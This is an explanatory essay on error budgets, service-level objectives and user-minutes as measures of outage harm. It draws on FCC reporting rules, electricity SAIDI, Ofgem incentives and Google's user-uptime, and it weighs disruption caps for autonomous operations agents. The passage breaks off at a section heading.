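# Error budgets and user-minutes as measures of operational harm, and as limits on autonomous agents

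## Service targets, error budgets and the example used throughout

An error budget is the amount of failure that the people who run an online service accept in a given period. If they aim for 99.9% of requests to succeed this month, the other 0.1% is the budget, and failures from outages, botched releases and broken hardware all count against it. The idea comes from site reliability engineering (SRE), the practice of having software engineers design and staff a company's operations. Google began doing this in 2003 with a team of seven. Google engineers speaking in Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives* credit Ben Treynor Sloss, who founded SRE at the company, with the reasoning behind error budgets, which is that 100% reliability is the wrong target for pretty much everything.

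*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, which describes AI systems that take over operations work at Google, still calls service objectives and error budgets the industry standard.

### Indicators, objectives and contracts

A *service level indicator* (SLI) measures how well a service is doing. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends using the ratio of good events to all events. The usual example is successful web requests divided by all web requests, but the document also lists "good user minutes" divided by total user minutes. Such a ratio ranges from 0% (nothing works) to 100% (nothing is broken).

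A *service level objective* (SLO) is a target for an indicator over a period, such as 99.9% over 30 days. Google favours a rolling window of four weeks, because every such window contains the same number of weekends and because users still remember a recent outage when a new month begins. Thirty days is still a common choice, and it keeps the arithmetic familiar.

A *service level agreement* (SLA) is a contract, explicit or implied, under which missing a target has consequences, such as a rebate or a penalty. People often say SLA when they mean SLO. To tell them apart, Google's *Service Level Objectives* suggests asking what happens if the service misses its target. If there is no explicit consequence, the target is almost certainly an SLO.

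The service target in a contract is usually lower than the one the provider works to internally. Google's *Embracing Risk* says the company might promise customers of its office software 99.9% availability per quarter and set a stricter internal target. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) explains that users grow unhappy well before the provider breaches a contract, so some services promise a lower figure while their engineers work to 99.99%.

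The error budget follows from the objective:

error budget = (1 − objective) × service demanded in the period

A service with an objective of 99.9% that receives 3 million requests in four weeks has an error budget of 3,000 failed requests. A single outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half the budget.

### Why the target stays below 100%

In the *Introduction* to Google's book on SRE, the founder of the discipline argues that users can't tell a service that is available 99.999% of the time from a perfect one. The laptop, home wifi router, internet provider and power grid between a user and the server together fail far more often than one time in 100,000. From its own measurements, Google puts the typical background error rate of internet providers between 0.01% and 1%.

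Each further step in reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the one before it, and the return can be small. For a service with $1 million in revenue, where every request has equal value, going from 99.9% to 99.99% adds only $900. A perfect record would also rule out change, since new features, security patches and new hardware all break things. The SRE teams attribute roughly 70% of outages to changes to a live system.

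Greatly exceeding the target also causes problems, because users come to depend on the reliability they get rather than the figure the provider publishes. This happened with Chubby, a service that other Google systems relied on, and Google responded with deliberate outages.

The founder names two exceptions to his argument, pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. The argument assumes that people barely notice interruptions or soon get over them, so it is weak where a single failure does lasting damage.

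The gap between the target and 100% is the error budget, which is available to spend. Before error budgets, Google's product developers earned credit for releasing quickly and its operations staff earned credit for stability, so each group had reason to obstruct the other. The budget gave both groups a shared measure. Developers may take risks with releases while some of the budget remains, but once it is used up, releases typically stop until the service recovers. *Understanding error budget overspend* (Hilton, Warner and Bramley, 2018) compares it to a household budget, which a family is free to use up as long as it does not overspend. Slides that Google presented in 2015 list faster change, less redundant capacity and a better quality of life as possible uses of the budget.

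### The example service

Take an imaginary service with exactly 100,000 users active in every minute of the day and night, and an objective of 99.9% over 30 days. Call one person without working service for one minute a *user-minute* of disruption. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, which gives:

- service demanded: 100,000 users × 43,200 minutes = 4.32 billion user-minutes
- error budget: 0.1% of that = 4.32 million user-minutes
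- the same budget as a total outage: 4.32 million ÷ 100,000 users = 43.2 minutes

The last line matches the figure that practitioners quote from memory for "three nines", about 43 minutes a month. The example uses flat traffic so that a minute at 4 a.m. counts the same as a minute at noon, though no real service has traffic this flat.

### Counting by time and by request

Engineers have two established ways of deciding how much failure has occurred, and the choice can change the score of an outage enormously.

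The older way to measure availability is to count time. A service with a target of 99.99% may be down for 52.56 minutes a year. This works well for a single machine that is either on or off, but badly for a service that runs in many places at once, because some part of it is nearly always answering requests. Google therefore prefers to count requests. A service with a daily target of 99.99% that handles 2.5 million requests a day may return 250 errors in that day. The same method works for jobs that have no users waiting, such as a nightly transfer between databases, by counting records instead of requests.

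Operators can still count time, but in a modified way. They divide the period into slices, mark each slice as good or bad according to whether the indicator met its target during that slice, and count the bad ones. Hilton and colleagues calculate how much of the budget has been used this way, and mention slices of a minute, an hour or even a day. Nobl9's *Reliability and error budget calculations*, the documentation of a commercial tool for tracking objectives, describes both this method, which it calls "time slices", and counting events, which it calls "occurrences".

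Suppose a fault on the example service cuts off 10% of users for ten minutes, all within one clock hour, and each user sends one request a minute. Here is the damage by each method, with 99.9% as the threshold for a good slice.

| Method | Failure counted | Budget for 30 days | Share spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole service up or down | 0 minutes | 43.2 minutes | 0% |
| Slices of one minute | 10 minutes | 43.2 minutes | 23% |
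| Slices of one hour | 1 hour | 0.72 hours | 139% |
| Slices of one day | 0 days | 0.03 days | 0% |
| Requests | 100,000 requests | 4.32 million requests | 2.3% |

The hour misses the target because about 1.7% of its requests failed, well over the permitted 0.1%. The day meets the target because the same errors are only 0.07% of its requests. The same fault therefore uses either all of the month's error budget or none of it, depending on whether the service is judged by the hour or by the day.

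The methods also give different results when traffic rises and falls. Suppose a service like the example, but with busy and quiet hours, goes down completely for ten minutes. Measured by time, the outage uses 23% of the budget whenever it happens. Measured by requests, it uses under 5% at night, if night traffic is a fifth of the average, and 69% at a peak of three times the average.

The two methods also differ in whether a budget can recover within a calendar month. When Nobl9 counts slices, it treats all future minutes as good, so the remaining budget can only shrink until the month ends. When it counts requests, each later success raises the ratio of good requests slightly.

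Of the two measures, the request count is better suited to limiting disruption because it grows with the number of people a fault affects. But it gives more weight to people who send more requests, so someone whose app checks for messages every second counts sixty times as much as someone who clicks once a minute. It also treats all failed requests alike, though Google concedes that a failed sign-up and a failed background check for email are different losses. Counting user-minutes gives each person equal weight, but it requires records that distinguish one user from another.

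### Reach, user-minutes and bad minutes

The *reach* of a disruption is the number of users it affects, or their share of all users. Multiplying the number of affected users by the duration in minutes gives the total in user-minutes. The fault above affected 10,000 people for ten minutes, a total of 100,000 user-minutes.

Large totals are hard to picture, and engineers often prefer to think in minutes of complete outage. A *bad minute* is one minute of outage for all users, or its equivalent when only some of them lose service:

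bad minutes = share of users affected × duration in minutes

user-minutes = bad minutes × number of active users

On the example service, one bad minute is therefore 100,000 user-minutes, and the monthly budget is 43.2 bad minutes. Weighting failures by the share of users affected is common practice. To rank the risks to a service, Brown, in *Know thy enemy*, multiplies the expected length of a failure by the percentage of users it affects. Treynor and colleagues do the same for a service split into five independent parts, where one complete outage and three outages of a single part come to 1 × 100% + 3 × 20%, or 1.6 complete outages.

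| Disruption on the example service | User-minutes | Bad minutes | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of users for 10 minutes | 100,000 | 1 | 2.3% |
| All users for 5 minutes | 500,000 | 5 | 11.6% |
| Half of users for 30 minutes | 1.5 million | 15 | 34.7% |
| All users for 43.2 minutes | 4.32 million | 43.2 | 100% |
| 1% of users for 3 days | 4.32 million | 43.2 | 100% |
| 0.1% of users for 30 days | 4.32 million | 43.2 | 100% |

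The conversion is this simple only because the number of active users is constant. On a service with fewer users at night, a complete outage at 4 a.m. loses fewer user-minutes than an equally long one at noon.

Nobl9's documentation uses "bad minute" differently, to mean a time slice that failed its threshold, however few users were affected. The ten-minute fault for 10% of users produced ten bad minutes by that definition, but only one by the weighted definition. Anyone who copies a figure from a monitoring tool into a calculation of user-minutes should check which definition the tool uses, because multiplying threshold minutes by the full number of users would overstate the harm tenfold in this example.

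### From a budget for teams to a cap on single actions

So far engineers have spent the error budget, but *agents* increasingly spend some of it too. Agents are AI systems that choose and carry out actions on live systems without a person approving each one. An agent with the right permissions can restart a server, change a configuration or delete a database, and any of these can cut off users' access to the service.

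Google already partly uses error budgets to limit autonomous agents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe an agent named AI Operator that investigates alerts and fixes minor incidents by itself, while critical operations still need a human engineer's consent. Each action an agent proposes goes through a risk assessment, whose inputs include the state of the error budget, deployments in progress, active incidents and the time of day. A cap would be blunter than this assessment, because it would forbid any single action that could cause more than a fixed amount of disruption.

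The 2015 slides from Google advise teams that spend their budget to bound their risk and to choose risks they can easily reverse. For an agent, the bound could be a number, such as one percent of the budget. For the example service, that is 43,200 user-minutes, enough for 26 seconds of total outage or for 1,000 people to lose service for 43 minutes. Could a share like that work as a limit on what one action may disrupt, and what harm could an agent still do within it?

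## Multiplying users by minutes, and what the product assumes

American phone companies have counted user-minutes for two decades because a federal rule requires it. In August 2004 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the country's telephone and radio networks, adopted a new test for which outages companies must report. Under the FCC's *Disruptions to Communications* (2004), a company must file a report if an outage lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects at least 900,000 user-minutes. An outage that affects 30,000 users for 30 minutes just meets both conditions.

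The previous rule required a report when at least 30,000 customers lost service for at least 30 minutes. An outage affecting 20,000 customers did not meet that threshold, however long it lasted. When users are multiplied by minutes, a longer outage can make up for fewer users, so an outage reaches 900,000 user-minutes after 45 minutes if it affects 20,000 users, and after 15 hours if it affects 1,000. The change also gave the FCC a common unit for landlines, mobile phones and satellites at the time it began requiring mobile and satellite companies to report outages.

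### Who counts as affected

The FCC counted users because it found the word "customers" ambiguous. A customer can be a household or a company with thousands of desks, and the FCC expected to hear of more outages at large organisations once it counted the people in them. Counting lines would also have missed many people, because an office switchboard may connect hundreds of extensions to the network through a few lines. Landline companies therefore count telephone numbers, although the FCC conceded that this can miss people whose extensions have no number of their own.

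Several companies wanted to count the calls that people tried to make and couldn't instead, which would have been a closer measure of the harm an outage actually did. The FCC objected that this count would leave out most of the people at risk, since a switch that fails at 3 a.m. blocks few calls but the same failure at noon could affect thousands of people. The FCC wanted to find weak points in the network rather than rank outages by their actual effect. With the attacks of September 11, 2001 in mind, it also argued that networks must be dependable at every hour because attacks, earthquakes and hurricanes can come at any time.

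The official user-minute therefore measures exposure. It includes everyone whose phone would have failed if they had tried to use it, even those who were asleep. The example service counts only people who are active at the time. If it had a million registered accounts and 100,000 active users, the FCC's method would give each outage ten times as many user-minutes. This overstates the harm done, but it suits a limit that has to apply before an action, when nobody knows how many people will be online if it goes wrong. An operator who counts exposure must compute the error budget the same way, or every outage will look ten times too large relative to the budget.

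One part of the rule still counts blocked calls. It covers tandem switches, which connect other switches and have no subscribers of their own, so there are no telephone numbers to count. Their operators must report an outage of at least 30 minutes that blocks 90,000 calls. If they can't count blocked calls as they happen, they look up how many calls the switch carried at the same hour on the same weekday in the previous 90 days, and the threshold drops to 30,000. The factor of three allows for people who redial when a call fails. The phone company Sprint asked the FCC to count only the calls blocked in the first 30 minutes. The FCC refused because most of these outages come from cable failures and can last for days.

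The FCC also had to decide how large an outage must be before a company has to report it. Staff at the Kansas Corporation Commission, a state regulator, asked for a threshold of 150,000 user-minutes instead of the FCC's 900,000, so that the reports would capture rural outages. If a town's 5,000 phone users all lose service, the outage reaches 150,000 user-minutes after 30 minutes and 900,000 after three hours. The FCC saw no need for the lower threshold. It said that its own could already bring in more rural reports, and that phone service is particularly vital in remote places, where people have fewer other ways to get help.

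That last remark supports Kansas's position more than the FCC's. If a lost minute does more harm in a remote town than in a city, a threshold that weights every minute equally will miss rural outages that matter.

### The rule in 2026

The 900,000 threshold has stayed the same through many amendments. eCFR's *Disruptions to Communications* (2026), the government's online edition of the regulations as of August 5, 2026, still has it, along with the same 30-minute minimum.

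The user counts in the current text can also be rough. When a switch fails, a mobile company multiplies the number of cell sites that went down by its average number of users per site, so a rural site counts for as many people as one in a city centre. For internet calls to mobile users, the company takes the number of simultaneous calls that the failed equipment could carry and multiplies it by eight. These shortcuts make the calculation easy, but any error in the estimated number of users carries over into the total user-minutes.

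The outage-reporting thresholds still don't cover internet access. The FCC's *Amendments to Resilient Networks Disruptions to Communications* (2024) proposed that mobile and fixed broadband providers also report outages, but the eCFR text of August 2026 lists no threshold for either.

### Customer-minutes in electricity

Electricity companies do the same multiplication and then divide by the number of customers they serve. The result is the *system average interruption duration index* (SAIDI), usually for a year:

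SAIDI = sum of (customers interrupted × minutes) ÷ customers served

If one fault cuts off 50,000 of a company's million customers for two hours, the loss is 6 million customer-minutes, or a SAIDI of 6 minutes. This is the same measure as the bad minute. The example service's monthly error budget equals a SAIDI of 43.2 minutes.

The electricity industry has kept the ambiguity that the FCC wanted to remove. It usually counts each account with a meter as one customer, so a hospital counts the same as a studio flat.

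American utilities mostly take their definitions from IEEE 1366, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. It leaves interruptions of five minutes or less out of SAIDI, and it lets a company set aside its worst days, which it calls *major event days*. To find them, the company takes the SAIDI of each day over five years and computes the natural logarithm of each value. With α as the mean of those logarithms and β as their standard deviation, the threshold is:

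threshold = e^(α + 2.5β)

If customers lose 0.2 minutes each on the median day and β is 1, the threshold is about 2.4 minutes. The company reports any day above it separately. If the logarithms followed a bell curve exactly, about 2.3 days a year would exceed the threshold.

The exclusion exists because one hurricane can outweigh years of ordinary faults and hide whether routine maintenance is getting better or worse. It is reasonable for judging routine work, but the headline figure then omits the days when customers lose the most.

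The FCC also treats disasters separately. When it activates its disaster reporting system, phone companies that file daily reports there no longer have to file ordinary outage reports. The FCC (2025) proposed extending this exemption to smaller disasters, for which companies send in information voluntarily by email or phone, but it rejected the idea in its *Third Report and Order* (2026). It did not want to lose ordinary reports, which give the cause of an outage and its effect on subscribers, when outages are most likely. Disaster reports describe the state of the equipment instead.

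### Paying companies by the minute

In Great Britain, the number of minutes customers spend without power affects what network companies earn. The regulator's Interruptions Incentive Scheme rewards or penalizes companies based on their performance against targets for two measures, which National Grid, one of those companies, defines in *Key performance targets*. *Customer interruptions* is the number of interruptions in a year as a percentage of customers connected. *Customer minutes lost* is the average number of minutes without power per customer, which is the same measure as SAIDI.

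The regulator Ofgem's *Annual report* (2026) covers 14 local networks owned by six groups. Over the two years to March 2025, the groups together incurred a net penalty of £50.89 million under the scheme, in 2020–21 prices. Northern Powergrid had the largest penalty, £18.72 million, while SP Energy Networks earned £4.85 million.

In 2024–25, ten of the 14 networks met their target for interruptions, but only three met their target for minutes lost. Six networks met the first target and clearly missed the second, so their average interruption must have lasted longer than the two targets together imply. Detecting this requires the number of interruptions as well as the total customer minutes lost.

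Two years of results are too few to show whether the payments change what companies do. The penalty for UK Power Networks fell from about £5.9 million in the first year to £0.43 million in the second, and Ofgem calls the improvement significant. But four of the six groups incurred penalties in both years, and a company could also have one good year because it happened to have fewer faults. Severe weather should explain less of the difference, because Ofgem can adjust for it. Its *Directions for Adjustment of Performance on Quality of Supply Targets* cover such events in 2024–25.

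The scheme has a clearer effect on reporting. National Grid publishes results calculated by the scheme's rules alongside a set of its own. In South West England, it recorded 59.01 interruptions per 100 customers in 2024–25 under the scheme's rules, against a target of 51.4.

The scheme also gives companies an incentive to get interruptions under three minutes, because it ignores any shorter than that. A company that installs automatic switches to restore power within two minutes can keep an interruption off its record. A repair crew that fixes a two-hour fault two minutes sooner can save each customer about as much time, but barely changes the score.

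In a policy paper, the UK government notes that Ofgem is reviewing whether the scheme remains fit for purpose. The paper also mentions separate funding for the worst-served customers. An average needs a supplement like this because long outages for a few customers barely change it. If ten homes in a region of a million customers lose power for a week, customer minutes lost rises by only a tenth of a minute.

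### Equal products, unequal harm

A phone outage that cuts off 900,000 people for one minute has the same total, 900,000 user-minutes, as one that cuts off ten people for 62.5 days each. Hardly anyone would call the two equally bad, though people may disagree about which is worse.

The one-percent limit suggested earlier for an agent on the example service has the same problem. With 43,200 user-minutes, the agent could cut off 43,200 people for one minute each or lock one person out for the whole 30 days.

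The product treats such cases as equal because it rests on this formula:

harm = c × (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ)

Here t₁ is the number of minutes the first user goes without service, t₂ is the number for the second, and so on. The harm of one minute is c. The formula assumes that a user's tenth minute without service is as bad as the first. It also assumes that c is the same for every user, and that nobody's loss depends on how many others are affected.

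#### Duration

The best evidence on duration comes from surveys about power cuts. Sullivan, Schellenberg and Blundell (2015), in *Updated Value of Service Reliability Estimates for Electric Utility Customers in the United States*, a report for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, pooled surveys that ten utilities ran between 1989 and 2012. Businesses estimated what an interruption would cost them, and households said what they would pay to avoid one. These are the estimated costs of a single interruption, in 2013 dollars:

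| Length | Household | Small business | Larger business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $4.50 | $520 | $15,241 |
| 1 hour | $5.10 | $647 | $17,804 |
| 8 hours | $17.20 | $4,690 | $84,083 |
| 16 hours | $32.40 | $9,055 | $165,482 |

If harm were proportional to time, doubling an outage's length would always double its cost. The cost nearly doubles when an outage lasts sixteen hours instead of eight, but it rises by only 13% for a household and 17% for a larger business when an outage lasts an hour instead of 30 minutes.

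A straight line fits the household figures quite well, with a cost of about $3.30 for losing power at all plus $1.80 for each hour. The fixed cost equals that of almost two more hours of interruption. On that line, ten separate one-minute interruptions cost a household about nine times as much as one ten-minute interruption, though both total ten user-minutes.

If the line is applied to power cuts, one minute without power for 900,000 households would cost about $3 million. Cutting off ten households for 62.5 days would cost about $27,000, less than a hundredth as much.

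That result is unpersuasive because the surveys did not cover two-month outages. People without power for that long may have to leave their homes, and those who depend on medical equipment may die. At some point, harm must start to rise much faster as an outage continues. The surveys are good evidence that harm is not proportional to duration within the first day, but they provide little evidence about longer outages.

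The surveys also don't show that online services have the same starting cost. Losing power for a minute can stop a production line or wipe out unsaved work, but someone whose messaging app fails for a minute will probably just try again. For such a service, the first minute may do almost no harm, and harm may begin only when people miss something they needed to do. Simply multiplying users by minutes could therefore understate the harm of short interruptions for one service and overstate it for another. An operator would have to study its own users to find out which applies. The surveys are also old, and Berkeley Lab has been working with utilities on new ones to replace them.

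#### Types of user

The table is even stronger evidence against the assumption that every customer's minute counts the same. An hour without power costs a larger business about 3,500 times as much as a household. Part of that gap exists because a large business has many people under one account, and counting users would remove that part. But counting users would not explain the gap for small businesses, which lose about 127 times as much as a household but have far fewer than 127 times as many people.

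#### Reach

The surveys don't show how harm per person changes with the number of people affected, because they asked each customer about an interruption of its own supply. There is reason to expect that it sometimes rises. A family that loses its phone line can borrow a neighbour's phone, but if the whole town loses service, nobody can call an ambulance. The FCC's remark about remote places rests on the same idea, that an outage does more damage where people have no substitute.

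An outage can also do more harm when it affects fewer users. If an exam website goes down for every student, the school postpones the exam, but if it goes down for only five, the exam may go ahead and those five may fail. Multiplying users by minutes still counts the second outage as a tiny fraction of the first.

### What the FCC leaves to other rules

The FCC has never relied only on multiplying users by minutes. The examples below show how its current rules for a landline company, as set out in the eCFR, would treat several outages.

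| Outage | User-minutes | Must the company report it? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million users for 29 minutes | 290 million | No |
| 900,000 users for 1 minute | 900,000 | No |
| 5,000 users for 2 hours | 600,000 | No |
| 30,000 users for 30 minutes | 900,000 | Yes |
| 10 users for 62.5 days | 900,000 | Yes |
| Equipment that routes emergency calls, for 30 minutes | Any number | Yes |
| A link whose loss costs a major airport its radar, for 30 minutes | Any number | Yes |

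The 30-minute minimum has the largest effect. An outage shorter than 30 minutes counts for nothing, however many people it affects, but once it reaches 30, all of its minutes count. The power surveys, by contrast, attribute a large part of an outage's cost to its first moments. The two need not conflict, because the FCC was deciding which outages should be reported, not measuring how much harm each one did. But anyone who borrows the user-minute from the FCC should note that the FCC used it together with this minimum.

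Emergency calls have their own rules. A company must report the loss of equipment that routes calls to 911, the American emergency number, if the loss lasts 30 minutes, however many users it affects. It must also report when emergency call centres lose the ability to see a caller's number or location, but only if the failure reaches 900,000 user-minutes. Voice calls may still go through during such a failure, so an ordinary measure of successful calls would not record it. The FCC included these failures because missing location data has determined whether people lived or died, even when the caller got through.

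The rules for airports don't depend on the number of users. An outage of at least 30 minutes qualifies if it disrupts half or more of an airport's air traffic control links, or if an airport or regional control centre loses its radar. It also qualifies if the aviation authority contacts the company's managers about it, or if the company's reporting staff know of any media coverage. Major military bases, nuclear power plants and important government offices get similar special treatment. A control tower has few telephone numbers, so its failure would count for fewer user-minutes than an equally long outage on a small shopping street.

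### Keeping the unit and adding to it

None of this forces an operator to give up user-minutes. The reply to the objections is that a simple unit is still useful if the operator adds corrections where they are needed. For example:

adjusted total = sum, over every user and interruption, of weight × (starting charge + minutes)

The weight is higher for users who suffer more, and the starting charge accounts for the harm done by any interruption, however short. With a starting charge of five minutes, chosen only for illustration, and a weight of one for everybody, a ten-minute fault for 10,000 users counts as 150,000 adjusted user-minutes instead of 100,000. Ten one-minute faults for the same users count as 600,000. An agent that kept restarting a server would therefore incur the starting charge for each interruption.

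However, the adjusted total can no longer be compared directly with the error budget. If one complete outage used exactly the example service's monthly budget of 4.32 million user-minutes, the starting charge would raise the adjusted total to 4.82 million. The service would exceed its budget while exactly meeting its objective. The operator could recalculate the budget, but the new figure would depend on how many separate interruptions the operator expected. It would be easier to keep two totals, with plain user-minutes for the objective and adjusted user-minutes for judging actions, though engineers would have to remember which was which.

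Weights can also be disputed, because somebody has to decide how much more a minute matters to a pharmacy than to a person watching videos, and the records may not identify the pharmacy as one. The FCC avoided this problem for the most critical users by putting them on a separate list, so it never had to decide how many ordinary phones were equivalent to an airport. An operator could similarly list systems or accounts that an agent may not disrupt, however few user-minutes would be lost. A hospital's account, for example, would be off limits, and the allowance would apply to users not on the list. Such a list is easier to defend than a weight of 10,000, and easier to check before an action.

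Lists need upkeep, however. In 2004 the FCC considered covering all of the country's more than 19,000 airports and settled on 806. The current list is narrower, covering only airports that the aviation authority classes as primary. The 988 suicide and crisis line entered the regulations in 2024, but its outages still count only if they reach 900,000 user-minutes. Companies must also confirm once a year that they have the right contact details for each emergency call centre they serve. Critical users left off the list get no protection, and listing systems whose outages matter does not address harms that involve no outage, such as leaked data.

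Corrections also tend to accumulate. The FCC introduced user-minutes as a common metric, but the eCFR text now includes several others. Companies that carry traffic over high-capacity lines must report the loss of 667 line-minutes. For tandem operators, the threshold is 90,000 blocked calls, or 30,000 if they work from past traffic. Companies that run the signalling network, which sets up calls, may have to substitute 500,000 lost messages for the 90,000 blocked calls, or 167,000 if they work from past traffic. Each threshold deals with a real difficulty in counting users, but with so many of them, few people could say from memory whether a given outage is reportable.

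An operator who limits an agent can handle fewer corrections than that. A starting charge and a short list of protected systems would deal with much of the trouble above. Very long outages for a few people need a further correction, such as a maximum length for any one user, or measurement over windows of different lengths to separate long outages from short ones. The operator should not copy the 30-minute minimum. It reduces paperwork for a phone company, but it would let an agent take the whole example service down for 29 minutes, using 67% of the month's error budget, without any of it counting against the agent's allowance.

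## Measuring lost user-minutes from request logs

To calculate lost user-minutes, an operator has to know who lost service and for how long. A phone company can look up how many numbers a failed switch served, but a fault in a large online service rarely affects such an easily counted group. It may stop some people from opening attachments while everyone else notices nothing. The operator does, however, have a log of the time, sender and outcome of each request.

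In *Meaningful Availability*, Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) describe how Google turns such logs into minutes. They call the measure *user-uptime*, and Google applied it to Gmail, Calendar, Docs, Drive and the rest of its office software, then called G Suite. An earlier post by Google (2008) used a similar phrase, "average uptime per user", for Gmail's reliability. According to Hauer and colleagues, however, Gmail used to report the share of successful requests, regardless of who sent them.

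### From requests to minutes

For years Google sent test requests at regular intervals to see which ones failed, but it never managed to imitate real use. Its applications have hundreds of types of operation, and searching a few documents is different work from searching millions. In one Gmail outage only attachments failed, so a test that opened plain messages would have found nothing wrong.

User-uptime therefore treats each person's own requests as the tests. The operator puts a user's requests in order of time and labels the gap between each request and the next:

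- If the gap is longer than a cutoff, the user was inactive and the gap doesn't count.
- If the gap is shorter and the earlier request succeeded, the gap is uptime.
- If the gap is shorter and the earlier request failed, the gap is downtime.

Adding up the gaps for every user u gives:

user-uptime = Σ uptime(u) ÷ Σ (uptime(u) + downtime(u))

Total downtime is measured in lost user-minutes and divided by the service demanded, so both the loss and the error budget can be calculated from the same logs.

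Without the cutoff, someone whose last request before a two-week holiday succeeded would add two weeks of uptime. This would overstate the service's availability, because people tend to retry until a request succeeds and then leave. Google sets the cutoff at the 99th percentile of the gaps between a user's requests, which for Gmail is 30 minutes. Hauer and colleagues tried multiples of that figure and found that the results barely changed.

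They could also have labelled each gap by the later request, or split it in half. The choice makes little difference if the service tends to fail and recover at random moments between requests, though it can matter when a program retries quickly. They used the earlier request because people think of an outage as starting when something fails and ending when it works again.

### A case with three users

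Suppose a service goes down for everyone from 12:10 to 12:20. Three people use it that hour. After a failure, Ana tries again a few minutes later, Ben's app retries every minute, and Chloe gives up.

| User | Successful requests | Failed requests | Uptime | Downtime | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12:00, 12:05, 12:22, 12:30 | 12:12, 12:16 | 20 min | 10 min | 0 min |
| Ben | 12:00, 12:20, 12:30 | Every minute from 12:11 to 12:19 | 21 min | 9 min | 0 min |
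| Chloe | 12:02, 12:50, 12:58 | 12:14 | 20 min | 0 min | 36 min |

The total is 61 minutes of uptime and 19 of downtime, so user-uptime is 61 ÷ 80, or 76%.

Ana's ten minutes are correct only by luck, because she noticed both the start and the end of the outage two minutes late. Chloe's failure adds nothing, because her next request comes 36 minutes later. If she had come back at 12:40, the log would have shown her without service for 26 minutes. The three of them actually lost 30 user-minutes to the outage.

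By the older measure, 10 of the 22 requests succeeded, or 45%. Nine of the 12 failures came from Ben's app. If the app had waited until 12:20 before trying again, the success rate would have been 71%, but Ben's downtime would still have been nine minutes.

### Why the share of successful requests misleads

Google recommends the *success ratio*, the share of requests that succeed, as an indicator, but it gives more weight to people who send more requests. Hauer and colleagues found that 1% of one large group of G Suite users made 62% of the requests. The average heavy user therefore counted about 160 times as much as the average person in the other 99%. A fault that blocked only these heavy users could make 62% of requests fail while almost everybody else kept working normally.

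Retries further distort the success ratio. One Gmail customer with more than 100,000 users had a much worse ratio than other customers because a few of its users had connected an outside program that copied their mailboxes. The program couldn't handle large mailboxes, and whenever a copy failed it immediately tried again. These failures lowered the whole company's success ratio but barely affected its user-uptime, and even the users who had connected the program could still read their email.

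Hauer and colleagues compared user-uptime and the success ratio by simulating an hour in which every request failed for 15 minutes, so the correct availability was 75%. They ran the simulation thousands of times with 10,000 users. Both measures centred on 75%, but user-uptime varied less from run to run. When the simulated users retried after failures, user-uptime stayed at 75% and the success ratio fell below it.

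The error can be large. Suppose each person sends one request a minute during the 45 good minutes. If they retry three times a minute during the 15 bad ones, as many requests fail as succeed, and the ratio is 50%. If they get discouraged and try only once every five minutes, three requests fail and the ratio is 94%.

The simulation was a fairly easy test for user-uptime because the outage hit all the simulated users at once and they kept trying. Google's live data offered no correct answer to compare with, and the paper reports no survey of what users noticed. The evidence from the live data is a set of cases where user-uptime and the success ratio disagreed and engineers found out why. These cases are persuasive evidence of the success ratio's faults, but weaker evidence that user-uptime measures the number of lost minutes correctly.

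The success ratio is still worth keeping. Over one 30-day period, both measures for Google Drive began to decline on day 4, levelled off on day 18 and recovered on day 26. On either measure alone, this looked like a single fault. When engineers plotted the two together, they saw the lines separate on day 18, because an attempted repair had introduced a new fault and users' software reacted to it differently.

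### Telling one long outage from many short ones

A monthly total of user-minutes has no information about when they were lost. Hauer and colleagues add it back with *windowed user-uptime*. They take every window of a given length in the month, such as every possible hour, calculate the availability in each, and keep the lowest. The result is the *minimal cumulative ratio* (MCR):

MCR(w) = minimum, over all windows of length w, of uptime ÷ (uptime + downtime)

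They repeat this for lengths from one minute to the whole month and draw the results as a curve. Suppose the example service has 40 minutes of complete outage in a month, either all at once or in single minutes 18 hours apart:

| Length of window | MCR, one outage of 40 minutes | MCR, 40 outages of one minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 33.3% | 98.3% |
| 1 day | 97.2% | 99.86% |
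| 30 days | 99.91% | 99.91% |

The monthly figures are identical, but the worst hours are nothing alike.

Google's curves for Drive and for Hangouts, its chat service, also met at the same monthly availability, published as 99.972% after Google rescaled its data to conceal the real values. The Hangouts curve bends sharply at about four hours, the length of its worst episode. Without that episode, Hangouts would have had a better month. The Drive curve has no sharp bend because Drive kept failing briefly, and it would keep losing time every month until engineers fixed the cause.

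The curve alone doesn't give engineers enough information to find a root cause, as a reader noted in a comment on *Meaningful availability* (2020), a blog post that summarises the paper. Google also records when each worst window began, so engineers know which minutes of the log to examine.

On this curve, a longer window generally looks better than a shorter one because it averages over more good time, but this is certain only if the longer window is a whole multiple of the shorter. For example, if two one-minute outages start an hour apart, a 60-minute window can contain only one minute of outage in total, while a 61-minute window can contain both outages. The worst 61 minutes therefore look worse than the worst 60. Doubling the window at each step avoids the problem.

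Windowing also can't show whether the same users are affected each time. If 100 of the example service's 100,000 users are locked out for all 30 days and keep trying, availability is 99.9% in every window, whatever its length. Availability is also 99.9% if the failures rotate evenly among all 100,000 users. To tell these cases apart, the operator has to add up each user's downtime separately.

### Errors in the number of users affected

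A total of lost user-minutes can be correct even when the count of affected users is wrong. Naldi (2014), in *A note on "The Need for End-to-End Evaluation of Cloud Availability"*, reviewed another team's tests of cloud services and warned that infrequent tests can miss short outages and give wrong estimates of how long outages last. Requests from occasional users can have the same problem, because they test the service infrequently.

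Suppose a fault cuts off 10,000 users of the example service for five minutes, and each user sends a request every 20 minutes. About 2,500 of them send one during the fault. If they keep to the same pace, the log shows each of them without service for 20 minutes, until their next request succeeds. The total of 50,000 user-minutes is correct, but it comes from a quarter of the affected users and four times the actual duration. Adding a fixed five minutes for each interrupted user, as in the adjusted total above, would therefore give 62,500 user-minutes instead of the 100,000 obtained by counting all 10,000 users.

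Now suppose the 2,500 have apps that retry every few seconds. The log then shows each of them down for about two and a half minutes, and the total falls to 6,250, an eighth of the earlier figure. This total roughly measures what people noticed, since the other 7,500 did not try to use the service during the fault. It may well be a better measure of harm, but an operator would not want the total for the same fault to change eightfold depending on how an app handles errors. The discrepancy shrinks when the time between people's requests is short compared with the outage.

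#### People who give up

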